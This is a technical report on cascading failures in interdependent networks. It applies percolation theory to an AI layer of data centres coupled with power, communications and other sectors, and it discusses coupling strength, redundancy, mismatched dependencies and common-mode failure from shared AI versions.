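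Bianconi and Dorogovtsev also give a formula for partly coupled trees, but in that formula each network is equally exposed to all the others, regardless of its position in the tree. This seems wrong for a star when q is well below 1, since damage has to cross two dependency links to get from one outer network to another.

The next table uses Dong and colleagues' equations to calculate illustrative figures for a hub with four outer networks and five links per node.

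| q | p_c for the hub | Share of the hub working just above p_c | Share of each outer network working once the hub is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | about 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0 |

Full coupling raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.76. Half coupling raises it only to 0.25, and the hub shrinks smoothly to nothing instead of collapsing. Halving the coupling q removes about nine tenths of the increase in the threshold.

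The reason is that half of each outer network's nodes no longer need the hub. Those nodes have an average of 2.5 links to one another, well above the one link that a random network needs to stay largely connected. Even if the hub disappeared, they would keep 45 per cent of the outer network in a giant component, and only 11 per cent of the autonomous nodes would be cut off from it. The chance that a hub node depends on a disconnected node in a given outer network is therefore at most about 0.5 × 0.11, or 5 per cent. With four outer networks, about 80 per cent of hub nodes escape harm from all of them, however badly damaged the hub is. Full coupling has no such lower limit, so each loss in the hub shrinks the outer networks, which shrinks the hub again, until everything has failed.

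Collapse becomes abrupt when q passes about 0.6, and between 0.5 and 0.8 a small increase in dependence greatly reduces robustness. The earlier upper estimates for finance, logistics and communications reach 0.5 or 0.6 if fallbacks lapse. The current estimates are at most 0.1, where the threshold is practically the same as for a hub with no outer networks.

That reassuring result depends on having five links per node. With three, and q still at 0.5, the autonomous half of an outer network has only 1.5 links per node and barely holds together. The hub's threshold is then about 0.76 and it collapses abruptly, whereas a lone network with three links per node has a threshold of 0.33. Reducing dependence on AI and adding links within each infrastructure can therefore partly substitute for each other, and a sparse infrastructure needs a much lower q to be safe.

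### Networks with many dependencies

Bianconi and Dorogovtsev found that the more other networks a network depends on, the more fragile it is, because a node fails if any node it depends on in another network fails. Links within an ordinary network have the opposite effect. A node stays connected as long as at least one of its neighbours does, so nodes with many links are the last to lose contact with the giant component.

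They showed this for a very large number of networks linked at random, in which a few networks had many dependencies and most had few. As damage increased, the networks with the most dependencies collapsed first and those with only one collapsed last. In a small, fully coupled star, by contrast, either all the networks keep a giant component or none does. When the coupling is partial, Dong and colleagues' star shows the same pattern as the large system. For example, the half-coupled hub collapses while each outer network still has 45 per cent of its nodes working.

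In Bianconi and Dorogovtsev's model, every dependency runs both ways, so a network that supports four others also depends on all four. An AI layer that serves four sectors might depend on only two of them, power and communications. Only those two dependencies would add to its fragility, because supporting a bank does not make a data centre more likely to fail. The AI layer is therefore not necessarily the most fragile part of the system, although the number of sectors it supports determines how far its failure spreads.

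### One-way dependence

If the outer networks depend on the hub but it doesn't depend on them, damage spreads outward once and does not come back. *Robustness of double-layer group-dependent combat network with cascading failure* (2022) gives the failure rule. A node in either network fails if it is disconnected from the largest component of its own network, but only a node in the dependent network also fails if it loses all its supports. In the paper's example, an attack on one supporting node cuts off another. Two dependent nodes then lose all their supports and fail, which disconnects two more. The cascade stops there because no supporting node depends on the ones that failed.

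The general equations in the 2011 review by Gao and colleagues cover the one-way star. Setting the hub's dependence on the outer networks to zero gives

P₁ = p(1 − e^(−kP₁))

P₂ = (1 − q + qP₁)(1 − e^(−kP₂)).

The hub behaves like a single network, with a threshold of 1/k. An outer network behaves as though it had lost, at random, the nodes whose supports dropped out of the hub's giant component. The number of outer networks appears in neither equation, so a one-way hub could support more sectors without becoming more fragile, though each added sector would still suffer if the hub failed.

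With five links per node and q = 1, the hub survives until it has lost 80 per cent of its nodes. The outer networks collapse earlier, when the hub has lost about 68 per cent, because the hub's losses spread to them and then disconnect more of their nodes. Their collapse is continuous. At p = 0.76, where a fully coupled two-way star has just collapsed completely, a one-way star still has about 74 per cent of its hub and 72 per cent of each outer network. Almost all of the extra fragility in the star law therefore comes from damage returning to the hub.

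The star described at the start of the report lies between these cases, because only power and communications also support the AI layer. If every dependency is complete, and power and communications do not depend directly on each other (which would create a loop), then these two networks and the AI layer behave like a fully coupled system of three networks, with a threshold of 0.62 at five links per node. Finance and logistics fail with the AI layer but do not contribute to its failure.

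Dependence can also be stronger in one direction than the other. A data centre without backup depends completely on its power supply, while few substations so far need an AI system. If all data centres depended on both power and communications, but only a tenth of the nodes in those two networks depended on the AI layer, the AI layer's threshold at five links per node would be about 0.205, almost the same as if it needed neither network. Losing data centres would barely affect the grid, so little damage would pass back to them, although a failure that began in the grid would still hit them hard. It might therefore be cheaper to break the cycle by keeping fallbacks in the outer networks than by making data centres independent of electricity.

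*Asymmetry in interdependence makes a multilayer system more robust against cascading failures* (2019) studies unequal dependence between individual nodes. In one of its settings, a high-degree node depends only weakly on a low-degree partner, while the partner depends strongly on it. The paper argues that real systems tend to work this way, since the failure of a minor node seldom has much effect on a major one. If so, standard models with equal dependence in both directions overstate how much damage spreads back to high-degree nodes.

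### Autonomous nodes

Lowering q means creating autonomous nodes, such as data centres with their own power supply, that keep working whatever happens in the other networks. Fallbacks like these cost money, so it matters how many nodes need one and which nodes they are.

In *Towards designing robust coupled networks*, Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues (2011) studied how many nodes must be autonomous for the collapse of two coupled random networks to become continuous. In networks with an average of four links per node, about 40 per cent had to be autonomous if they were picked at random, but just under 10 per cent was enough if the nodes with the most links were picked. With exactly 10 per cent of nodes autonomous and picked at random, the networks fell apart after close to 45 per cent of the nodes in the damaged network had failed. Picking the nodes with the most links in both networks raised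 this to about 65 per cent, compared with the 75 per cent that one such network can lose on its own.

Owners of existing infrastructure may find it easier to cut individual dependency links than to redesign the whole system. Schneider and colleagues tested cutting links by making both nodes of a dependent pair autonomous. Choosing pairs by the degree of the node in the network where the damage started was hardly better than choosing at random, but choosing by the degree of its partner in the other network worked much better. Autonomy doesn't shield a node from the initial damage, so a well-connected node in the damaged network can still fail at the start. But if its failure takes down a well-connected partner, many of the partner's neighbours lose contact too, and more damage spreads back to the first network. If failures are most likely to begin in the AI layer, fallbacks help more at the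 best-connected substations and telephone exchanges than at substations paired with the best-connected data centres.

When a network consists of clusters joined by a few links, the nodes that bridge the clusters may have few links of their own, so degree can miss them. Schneider and colleagues found that betweenness, the number of shortest paths that run through a node, identified these nodes better. They applied it to the Italian map of 39 communication servers and 310 power-grid nodes, and reported that making four servers autonomous substantially improved robustness. The map pairs each server with the nearest station, and the choice of those four is only as reliable as that pairing.

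Protecting a node against the initial damage is different from making it autonomous. *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack* (2010) gave high-degree nodes a lower chance of failing at the start. This helps a great deal in a single scale-free network, but the threshold for coupled ones stayed well above zero. A fireproof data centre still loses power if the minor substation that feeds it fails. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), a later review, reaches the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues' 2011 review, though, lists protecting high-degree nodes against attack among its ways to strengthen coupled networks. Such protection helps when an attack targets those nodes, but it is a poor substitute for autonomy when the danger comes through a dependency link.

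A low threshold can also make networks with very uneven degrees seem safer than they are. The 2011 review cites unpublished work which found that p_c for partly coupled scale-free networks is zero whenever q is below 1, although cascades still shrink the giant component considerably. *Triple point induced by targeted autonomization on interdependent scale free networks* (2013) describes how this can happen. When the autonomous nodes are chosen at random, the working part shrinks abruptly at a certain level of damage but doesn't vanish, because autonomous nodes keep some high-degree nodes connected. Such a system has survived by the definition of p_c, even though many of its customers might have lost service.

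### Several supports per node

The other main lever is to give a node more than one support. In the model of Shao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations*, a node in either of two networks keeps working as long as at least one of its supports in the other network does. If each node has c supports on average, scattered at random, and the damage strikes only network A, the surviving shares are

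P_A = p(1 − e^(−cP_B))(1 − e^(−kP_A))

P_B = (1 − e^(−cP_A))(1 − e^(−kP_B)).

The new factor in each equation is the chance that a node has at least one working support. With four links and an average of four supports per node, the threshold p_c is about 0.43, compared with 0.61 for the same pair of networks with one support per node and 0.25 for a single network. As the number of supports grows, the threshold approaches 0.25 and the networks act like independent ones. The collapse is still abrupt for any finite number of supports, so redundancy makes it less likely but doesn't make it easier to anticipate.

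Shao and colleagues assigned supports at random, so some nodes had none and failed at the outset. About 2 per cent of nodes have no support when the average is four, but 37 per cent would have none if the average were one. A planner would therefore do better to set a minimum for each site, because the average is a poor measure of how safe the worst-supplied sites are.

*Percolation of a general network of networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to any number of networks. As an illustration, suppose the hub has four outer networks and each node has five links. Each hub node has the same number of supports in every outer network, each outer node has that many in the hub, and a node needs only one working support in each network that supports it. The threshold is about 0.71 with two supports, 0.47 with three and 0.37 with four, compared with 0.76 for single supports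 in matched pairs. Doubling the supports helps surprisingly little because the supports in the two directions are no longer matched, which is very harmful by itself. The second support mostly offsets this harm, and the large gain comes with the third.

Extra supports help only if a node can work with fewer than it has. Dong, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Robustness on distributed coupling networks with multiple dependent links*, studied nodes that need at least M working supports. Adding support links lowered the threshold, while raising M increased it. When the average number of supports was not well above M, the system was on the edge of collapse before any damage. For example, a second power feed protects a data centre if either feed can carry the full load, but adds another point of failure if the data centre needs both.

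Radicchi and Bianconi (2016), in *Redundant interdependencies boost the robustness of multiplex networks*, applied the same reasoning to whole networks. They thought it implausible that real systems would keep adding networks if each one made them weaker, as the star law implies. In their model, a node needs only one of its counterparts in the other networks to be working, and adding a third network then makes the system stronger. They tested this rule and the usual one on 183 US airports served by American, Delta and United in January 2014. When they added the third airline, more airports stayed connected under their rule, which requires at least two carriers, but fewer did under the usual rule, which requires all three.

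For an AI layer, which of the two rules applies depends on what a second AI system is for. A grid operator is safer with two independent systems than with one if either can supply its switching decisions. But if one system forecasts demand, the other acts on the forecast, and the operator needs both to operate, the second system makes the operator more fragile.

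## Theory: when the AI layer depends on the networks it runs

In the fully coupled star, each data centre and its substation depend on each other, so a failure that passes from one to the other and back returns to a node that has already failed. In practice, a data centre may instead buy power from one substation and send switching decisions to another. The second substation may rely on a telephone exchange that itself needs the AI layer.

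In such a system, "feedback" can mean either a dependency loop between whole networks or mismatched pairing between nodes, as when a data centre depends on a substation that depends on a different data centre.

A small example with four data centres, four substations and four telephone exchanges, with each set numbered 1 to 4, shows the difference between them. Each data centre needs the substation with the same number, each substation needs the exchange with the same number, and each exchange needs the data centre with the same number, so the three networks form a dependency loop. If data centre 1 burns down, exchange 1 fails and then substation 1 fails. Only data centre 1 depends on substation 1, and it is already down, so the damage ends at three nodes.

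The next example changes only the exchanges' dependencies. Exchange 1 relies on data centre 2, exchange 2 on data centre 3, exchange 3 on data centre 4, and exchange 4 on data centre 1. A diagram of the three networks would look the same as before. But when data centre 1 burns down, exchange 4, substation 4 and data centre 4 also fail. Exchange 3 fails next, and the failures continue round the loop until all twelve nodes are down, without any failure spreading through a connectivity link.

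Mismatched pairing can occur with only two networks. Suppose data centre 1 draws power from substation 1, which takes instructions from data centre 2. Data centre 2 draws power from substation 2, which takes instructions from data centre 3. Losing data centre 3 then brings down the other four nodes.

Little applied research covers mismatched pairing. Only one study in the review by Mahabadi and colleagues allowed it, in a model of roads and sewers. Several sewer lines can run under the same road, and the failure of any of them can close it. The study did not explain how the mismatch affected robustness, although real infrastructures are usually coupled this way, according to the review. The evidence below is therefore theoretical, and the figures for an AI layer are illustrative calculations from the published equations.

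### A one-way loop

Suppose that every network in a one-way loop is a random graph with average degree k, and that a share q of its nodes each depend on a random node in the next network. Every network loses a random share 1 − p of its nodes at the start. In their 2011 review, Gao and colleagues give the share of each network that survives as

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))(1 − q + qP).

The first two factors are the same as for a single network. The third is the chance that a node has the support it needs, either because it is autonomous (1 − q) or because it depends on a node that works (qP). The number of networks does not appear because each network depends only on the next one and all of them are in the same condition, so the result is the same for a loop of three networks as for a loop of thirty.

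At q = 1 the third factor is P. Dividing both sides by P leaves 1 = p(1 − e^(−kP)), which has no solution because the right-hand side is always below 1, so P must be 0. This is true even at p = 1, with no initial damage, because a large random graph always contains a few isolated nodes and their failure is enough to start the collapse.

Partial coupling is much less dangerous. If the collapse is continuous, the equation for very small P reduces to p_c = 1/(k(1 − q)). With five links per node and q = 0.5, p_c is 0.40, so each network can lose 60 per cent of its nodes before the giant component shrinks to nothing. At q = 0.8 the collapse is abrupt, and P drops from about 0.25 to zero at a threshold of about 0.88. At q = 0.9, losing little more than 1 per cent of the nodes in each network causes collapse, although about 60 per cent still work just before it. Above about q = 0.93, the loop fails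 even with no initial damage.

These thresholds can't be compared directly with the earlier ones for the star, where only the hub lost nodes at the start. The next table therefore shows what happens to a loop of three networks when only the AI layer loses nodes at the start.

| q | p_c, all three networks damaged | p_c, only the AI layer damaged | p_c for the hub of a star with four outer networks |
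|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 1 | nothing survives | nothing survives | 0.76 |

At half coupling the loop is about as robust as the star. When only one network is damaged, the length of the loop also matters. At q = 0.5 the threshold falls from 0.28 for two networks to 0.24 for three and 0.22 for four, because the autonomous nodes in each network stop part of the damage as it spreads around the loop.

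The strength of coupling can also differ between networks, and a single weak dependency protects the whole loop. Suppose every data centre depends on power and every substation on communications, but only a tenth of the exchanges depend on the AI layer. With five links per node, the AI layer has a threshold of about 0.23, close to the 0.20 it would have alone. If all the exchanges depended on the AI layer, nothing would survive.

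### Why full coupling creates long chains

The equation shows that a fully coupled loop cannot survive, and the dependency links explain why. Suppose each network has N nodes, and each node has exactly one randomly chosen partner in the next network. A chain of dependencies that starts at one data centre and goes once round the loop ends at a random data centre, which has a one in N chance of being the one where it started. Otherwise, the chain continues round the loop again.

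Bianconi and Dorogovtsev calculated how many laps the chain takes to return. On each lap it can reach only the starting node or an unvisited one, so its chance of closing rises as the unvisited nodes run out. That rise exactly offsets the falling chance that the chain is still open, so every number of laps from 1 to N is equally likely. The chain through a typical data centre therefore includes about half of all data centres.

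When one node in such a cycle fails, the whole cycle fails, so after r random failures, an average of only 1/(r + 1) of the nodes are in cycles without a failure. One failure destroys half of the system on average, nine destroy 90 per cent, and 99 destroy 99 per cent, whether each network has ten thousand nodes or ten million. Gao and colleagues argued similarly in their 2010 paper that the average cycle has about N/ln N nodes, so about ln N failures should reach almost all of them. For a million nodes, that is about 14 failures. Connectivity links then spread the damage further.

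The cycles break up when some nodes are autonomous, because a chain ends when it reaches a node that needs nothing from the next network. If each node in the chain has a chance q of depending on another, the chain continues for an average of q/(1 − q) further nodes. This average is one node at q = 0.5, nine at q = 0.9 and 99 at q = 0.99, so most of the danger is near full coupling. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* reports that the probability of a chain of a given length falls exponentially with that length when q is small, and that chains as long as the system appear as q approaches 1.

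Matching nodes in pairs does not by itself prevent long chains. Bianconi and Dorogovtsev's loop has two-way dependencies, so a data centre and its substation depend on each other, as do the substation and its exchange. But the exchange's other partner is a random data centre, and this randomness leaves a fully coupled loop with no giant component. A utility could check that the data centre it supplies is also the one it relies on, but it would need to see the arrangements in all three sectors to know whether the chain closes.

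### A data centre matched with its own substation

A chain that returns to its starting node after one lap cannot spread damage in this way. The literature calls the nodes in such a chain replica nodes, and they can be pictured as having the same number in every network, as in the first example above. Gao and colleagues pointed out in the 2010 paper that their loop-free law still holds in this case, because its proof uses only the one-to-one correspondence between nodes.

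Bianconi, Dorogovtsev and Mendes proved this for every arrangement of fully coupled networks, including a ring, in *Mutually connected component of network of networks with replica nodes* (2014). It holds for the same reason as in stars and chains, which is that one node's failure brings down the rest of the group as long as dependencies connect the whole group.

For example, the earlier calculation gave a threshold of 0.62 for the AI layer, power and communications, assuming that power and communications did not depend directly on each other. Adding direct links between those two would leave the threshold at 0.62 if the nodes were matched, but nothing would survive if the new links were random.

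Physically, matching means that a data centre makes the switching decisions for the substation that powers it. Both would also use the same exchange, which would depend only on them. A utility that ran its AI next to the substation it controls, with a dedicated local exchange, would come close to this arrangement. A fire could then disable the group, but the failure could spread to other groups only by disconnecting their nodes from the rest of their own networks.

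Cloud computing makes this arrangement harder to keep. A provider that sends each request to whichever site has spare capacity may run a substation's software in another part of the country. But if several sites can answer the request, the substation has several supports, which protects the networks more than matching does. The general equations in the 2011 review cover nodes with several randomly chosen supports. With five links per node and two independent supports for each node, a fully coupled loop survives until every network has lost about 28 per cent of its nodes. With three supports, the figure is 42 per cent. A perfectly matched loop of three networks with single supports survives a loss of only 15 per cent in each.

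The choice therefore involves more than whether the AI is local or distant. A distant service with one fixed site and no substitute is the worst arrangement, because it provides neither matching nor redundancy.

A compromise is to keep dependencies within a city. *Resilience of Networks Formed of Interdependent Modular Networks* (Shekhtman, Shai and Havlin, 2015) modelled a one-way loop in which a power station and a communication tower can depend on each other only if they are in the same city, while connectivity links also run between cities. In all the networks, the initial attack hit nodes with links to other cities. With few cities, the system first broke abruptly into separate cities that still worked, and each city collapsed only after further damage. With many, the whole system collapsed in a single transition.

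Keeping dependencies within a city does not prevent mismatched pairing, because partners are still assigned at random there. At q = 1, the equation that Shekhtman and colleagues use again gives total collapse. But a chain of dependencies cannot leave the city in which it began. The model may also overstate the harm of the first break to residents. It counts only the largest component, so a split into ten equal cities appears as a 90 per cent loss even if all ten still have power.

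### Mismatched pairing between two networks

When all networks suffer equal damage, the length of the loop does not matter, so the same equation describes two networks that depend on each other at random. Comparing it with the equation for matched pairs isolates the effect of the mismatch. Both networks in the next table have five links per node and start by losing the same share of nodes, chosen at random.

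| q | p_c, matched | P just above p_c, matched | p_c, mismatched | P just above p_c, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | nothing survives | nothing survives |

The mismatch has no effect on the threshold up to a coupling of 0.5. At 0.7 it causes an earlier but smoother collapse, and at 0.9 it cuts the tolerable loss from 34 per cent to about 1 per cent. The paper on spatially embedded networks reports a similar pattern for square lattices, where the fully coupled threshold rises from about 0.83 with matched pairs to 1 with mismatched ones.

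The abrupt collapses in the right-hand columns contradict a claim in *Percolation of a general network of networks* (2013). In that paper, Gao and colleagues state that random networks with mismatched pairing show only continuous collapse. They study systems in which each network depends on m others, and their equation is

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))(1 − q + qP)^m.

At m = 1, this is the loop equation. The 2011 review by four of the same authors reports an abrupt collapse in this case when q is large.

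The disagreement comes from a sign. Rearranging the equation gives 1/p as a function of P:

1/p = (1 − e^(−kP))(1 − q + qP)^m / P.

If the right-hand side always fell as P grew, the giant component would shrink smoothly as damage increased. The 2013 paper's proof that the right-hand side always falls contains a sign error. The second term of the derivative, which contains mq/(1 − q + qP), has a minus sign where it should have a plus. Once this is corrected, the two terms have opposite signs and the proof fails.

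A numerical test confirms this. The review's example of an abrupt collapse has k = 6 and q = 0.8. At m = 1, the right-hand side rises from 1.20 when P is close to zero to about 1.27 at P = 0.135, then falls. The giant component therefore survives below p = 0.83, where a continuous collapse would have ended, and disappears at about p = 0.79 with 13.5 per cent of the nodes still working.

With the sign corrected, collapse at m = 1 is abrupt when q exceeds k/(k + 2), which is 0.71 for five links per node. The paper on spatially embedded networks gives a general condition for abrupt collapse that leads to the same formula. The correction also changes the thresholds. For k = 5 and q = 0.8, the 2013 formula p_c = 1/(k(1 − q)^m) gives 1 at m = 1, which would mean the system fails without any damage. The underlying equation gives a threshold of 0.88, and an undamaged system keeps about 96 per cent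 of its nodes.

Another model from the same year also produces abrupt collapse. *Percolation on interacting networks with feedback-dependency links* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2013) models two random networks joined by both mismatched dependencies and connectivity links. As coupling increased, the collapse changed from continuous to abrupt. When there were few connectivity links between the networks, the giant component jumped to a smaller size and then shrank smoothly over an intermediate range of coupling. Networks with mismatched dependencies were more fragile than those with matched ones. Adding connectivity links between the networks made little difference when coupling was weak but strengthened the system when coupling was strong. The theory matched simulations of networks with 100,000 nodes each.

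### Dependence on several networks

An infrastructure may need several others at once. A bank, for example, might need AI, power and communications. With m supporting networks, the continuous threshold rises to 1/(k(1 − q)^m). Setting this equal to 1 gives the maximum tolerable q for mismatched pairing:

q_max = 1 − (1/k)^(1/m).

With eight links per node and three supporting networks, the maximum is 0.50. Gao and colleagues find a maximum of about 0.546 for matched pairs.

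The sign error does not affect this comparison. With the correct sign, collapse becomes abrupt when q exceeds k/(k + 2m). For m = 2 or more, that value is never below q_max, so as q rises, the system fails even without damage before an abrupt collapse becomes possible. At m = 1, the formula for q_max is wrong. For five links per node it gives 0.80, while the equation allows about 0.93.

The two maxima, which look close, mark only the point at which nothing is left. The next table shows how much of an undamaged system works before that point, with eight links per node and three supporting networks.

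| q | Share working with no initial damage, matched | Share working with no initial damage, mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 | 0 |

With mismatched pairing, the system begins to collapse when q is about one third. A failed node has an average of q dependents in each of the m networks that rely on its network, so it directly causes an average of mq further failures. When mq is greater than 1, even a few isolated nodes can set off a cascade that grows until most dependents have already failed. With matched pairing, one of those m networks is the one the failure came from, and the partner there is already down. Each failure then causes only (m − 1)q more, which passes 1 only at q = 0.5. An operator who kept a mismatched system just below the published maximum of 0.50 would therefore already be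 well above the threshold for collapse.

The isolated nodes that start these collapses are partly a product of the random graph. The 2013 paper attributes the absence of abrupt collapse to these nodes, and predicts that abrupt collapse would return if only nodes in the giant components depended on each other. Abrupt collapse does occur in the paper's random regular networks, which have no isolated nodes. Engineers seldom build a substation with no lines, so planned infrastructure might stay intact at higher coupling than the table suggests and then collapse suddenly when something fails.

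The same counting of failures works for an AI layer with unequal dependencies. Suppose that all data centres need both power and communications and have no backup, while a tenth of substations and a tenth of exchanges need the AI layer. Let b be the share of substations that need an exchange, and of exchanges that need a substation, with all partners chosen at random. On average, a failed substation directly disables b exchanges and one data centre, and the loss of that data centre disables another 0.1 substations and 0.1 exchanges. Each failure in power or communications therefore leads to an average of b + 0.2 more in those two networks, and cascades grow once b is greater than 0.8. If the share that needs the AI layer rises from a tenth to three tenths, the limit on b falls to 0.4. The system can therefore tolerate less dependence on AI when power and communications depend more on each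 other.

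## Theory and experiments on identical copies failing together

The calculations so far assumed that the initial damage hits nodes independently and at random. If an AI layer has 1,000 data centres and each is down 1 per cent of the time, about ten are down at a typical moment, and the chance that 240 are down at once is negligible. A hub that collapses only after losing 24 per cent of its nodes, like the one in the fully coupled star with five links per node, therefore looks very safe.

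Identical copies violate the assumption that failures are independent, because one bad update or shared flaw can take p from near 1 to near 0. The hub then collapses whether its threshold p_c is 0.2 or 0.76, so extra links and better pairing, which work by lowering p_c, give no protection.

An outer node with three supports that all run the same model is no safer from a failure of that model than a node with only one support.

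### Common-mode failure and cascades

Nodes in a common-mode failure need not depend on one another, unlike those in a cascade. If two banks in different countries install the same faulty model, both may stop screening payments in the same minute. Cutting every link between the banks would not prevent this, though it might well stop a cascade.

Thapa and colleagues define common-mode failure and cascading failure separately but also list common models among the pathways of a cascade, which blurs the distinction. For the hub model, it is clearer to say that the common-mode failure sets the initial value of p and that dependency links then spread the loss. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 followed this sequence, disabling many computers directly and then the services that relied on them.

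### Losing the whole hub

The one-way star, whose hub needs nothing from the outer networks, gives the simplest case. With the hub gone, the equation for each outer network becomes

P₂ = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−kP₂)).

This is the equation for a single random network that has lost a share q of its nodes. The remaining nodes have an average of k(1 − q) links to one another, and this average must exceed one for the network to keep a giant component. An outer network therefore survives the loss of the hub only if q is below 1 − 1/k, which is 0.8 for an average of five links per node.

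As in the partly coupled two-way star, about 45 per cent of each outer network still works at q = 0.5, and nothing works above q = 0.8. The figures are the same for both stars because the outer networks cannot further damage a hub that has already failed.

With three links per node, the half-coupled network keeps only 29 per cent of its nodes, and the limit on q falls to two thirds. By the earlier estimates, q is now 0.1 or less for every use of AI considered. At 0.1, an outer network with five links per node would keep about 89 per cent of its nodes. If fallbacks lapse and q for fraud screening reaches 0.6, the finance network would keep 32 per cent.

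Those estimates of q assumed a one-day outage. A flaw that takes engineers a week to find would outlast more grace periods, so q would be higher. Since the hub fails completely, q and k are the only quantities in the equation that an operator can change, and only before the failure.

### Running several versions

Another defence is to stop the whole hub from failing at once. Suppose it runs c versions of the AI, each on an equal share of nodes scattered at random. If one version fails everywhere, p falls to 1 − 1/c. Random placement makes the loss look like ordinary random damage, so the earlier thresholds apply. (If each version served its own region, the loss would resemble regional damage instead.)

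The fully coupled five-network star has a threshold of about 0.76. With four versions, losing one leaves p at 0.75, and all five networks collapse. With five versions, losing one leaves p at 0.80, and about 67 per cent of the nodes in every network still work. The star needs nine versions to survive losing two at once.

Equal shares matter because the failure of the most common version does the most damage. If five versions had shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent and the most common one failed, p would fall to 0.70 and this star would collapse. No version can safely run on more than about 23 per cent of the hub.

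Weaker coupling reduces the number of versions needed to survive the loss of one. In the partly coupled star, the threshold is 0.60 at q = 0.8, so three versions are enough. At q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, and two are enough.

Too few versions can be worse than one. Suppose each version has a 1 per cent chance of failing completely in a given year, independently of the others. A fully coupled star with a single version then has a 1 per cent chance of collapse. With four versions, any one failure is enough to bring it down, and the chance rises to almost 4 per cent. With five, two must fail together, and it drops to about 0.1 per cent. (These figures, like the others for an AI layer, are illustrative calculations.)

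### Ways to model a shared flaw

Reliability engineers use a beta factor, β, for the share of a component's failures that they attribute to causes common to a whole group. They attribute the rest to the component's own faults. In PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

For an AI layer with x = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the model gives a p of about 0.99 in 999 periods out of 1,000 and zero in the other. The average is 0.99, the same as if all failures were independent. An operator who knows only the average availability of the data centres therefore can't tell how likely the hub is to collapse.

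The hard part is deciding which components belong to a group. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, components in a group are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The NRC also says that uncertainty about how to model common causes can lead analysts to overestimate them. AI systems raise the same difficulty. Two utilities may run the same model with different instructions, data and tools, and a flaw in the model may affect only one of them.

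Physicists have also modeled dependencies within a single network. If one member of a dependency group fails, the whole group fails, which can disconnect nodes in other groups, causing those groups to fail too. *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks* (2010) gave the first analytical treatment of networks with both connectivity and dependency links, and *Percolation in networks composed of connectivity and dependency links* (2011) studied groups of fixed and varying sizes.

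For random groups of s nodes in a random graph, the reasoning behind the star law gives

P = [p(1 − e^(−kP))]^s,

because all s members must survive the initial damage and stay connected. With five links per node, the threshold is 0.20 without groups, 0.70 for pairs and 0.95 for groups of five. Groups of thirteen or more collapse with no initial damage at all.

Within an AI layer, this model fits sites that must all agree before any of them acts. It also fits sites that share an owner, since, as the 2010 paper notes, the failure of one company may leave the owner unable to finance the others. But a fire in one data centre doesn't stop copies of the same AI model elsewhere, so treating all copies as a dependency group would greatly exaggerate the effect of ordinary faults.

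Colour-avoiding percolation comes closest to addressing version diversity. In *Optimal redundancy against disjoint vulnerabilities in networks*, Krause, Danziger and Zlatić (2015) gave each node a colour for its vulnerability, such as its owner, location or a material it relies on. Two nodes are colour-avoiding connected if, for every colour, some path between them avoids all nodes of that colour. A second path therefore doesn't protect against a vendor's failure if both paths run through that vendor's nodes.

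To find the largest such group, Krause and colleagues delete one colour, find the largest remaining component, put the colour back and repeat with the next one. They keep the nodes that are in, or directly linked to, every one of these components. With C equally common colours placed at random, deleting one leaves each node with an average of k(1 − 1/C) links, and this has to exceed 1. The minimum average degree is therefore

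k = C/(C − 1),

which is 2 for two colours and 1.25 for five. An AI layer with five links per node could stay connected with only two versions if no other network depended on it and it depended on none. The fully coupled star needs five because the outer networks amplify the loss.

Unequal shares have much the same effect here as in the star. Krause, Danziger and Zlatić (2016) found in *Color-avoiding percolation* that the most common colours set the threshold and rare ones make little difference. Moving nodes away from the dominant vendor would therefore help more than adding another tiny vendor.

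The original definition assumes that the two end nodes stay safe, which suits a message that has to avoid eavesdroppers. Molontay and Varga (2018), in *On the complexity of color-avoiding site and bond percolation*, proposed a weak form for failures that destroy nodes. When a colour fails, its nodes drop out and only the others have to stay connected. This form fits a failed AI version better. It is also easier to compute, because Molontay and Varga found a polynomial-time method for it and proved that the original form is NP-complete.

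Krause and colleagues tested the original form on the internet, using a router's country of registration as its colour. Of 49,743 routers, 26,228 could reach one another whichever single country their paths had to avoid. Routers in highly connected countries such as the United States did worse than those in less connected ones, probably because many of their neighbours were in the same country. An AI layer could have the same weakness if a vendor's sites mostly connected to each other.

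### Programs written separately

All these calculations are too optimistic if different versions share flaws. Software engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. This should make the system much more reliable if the versions fail independently.

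In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat that should be intercepted. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on the main set of one million.

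Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. If each program failed independently on one test in a thousand, eight would practically never fail on the same test, even in a million tests. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

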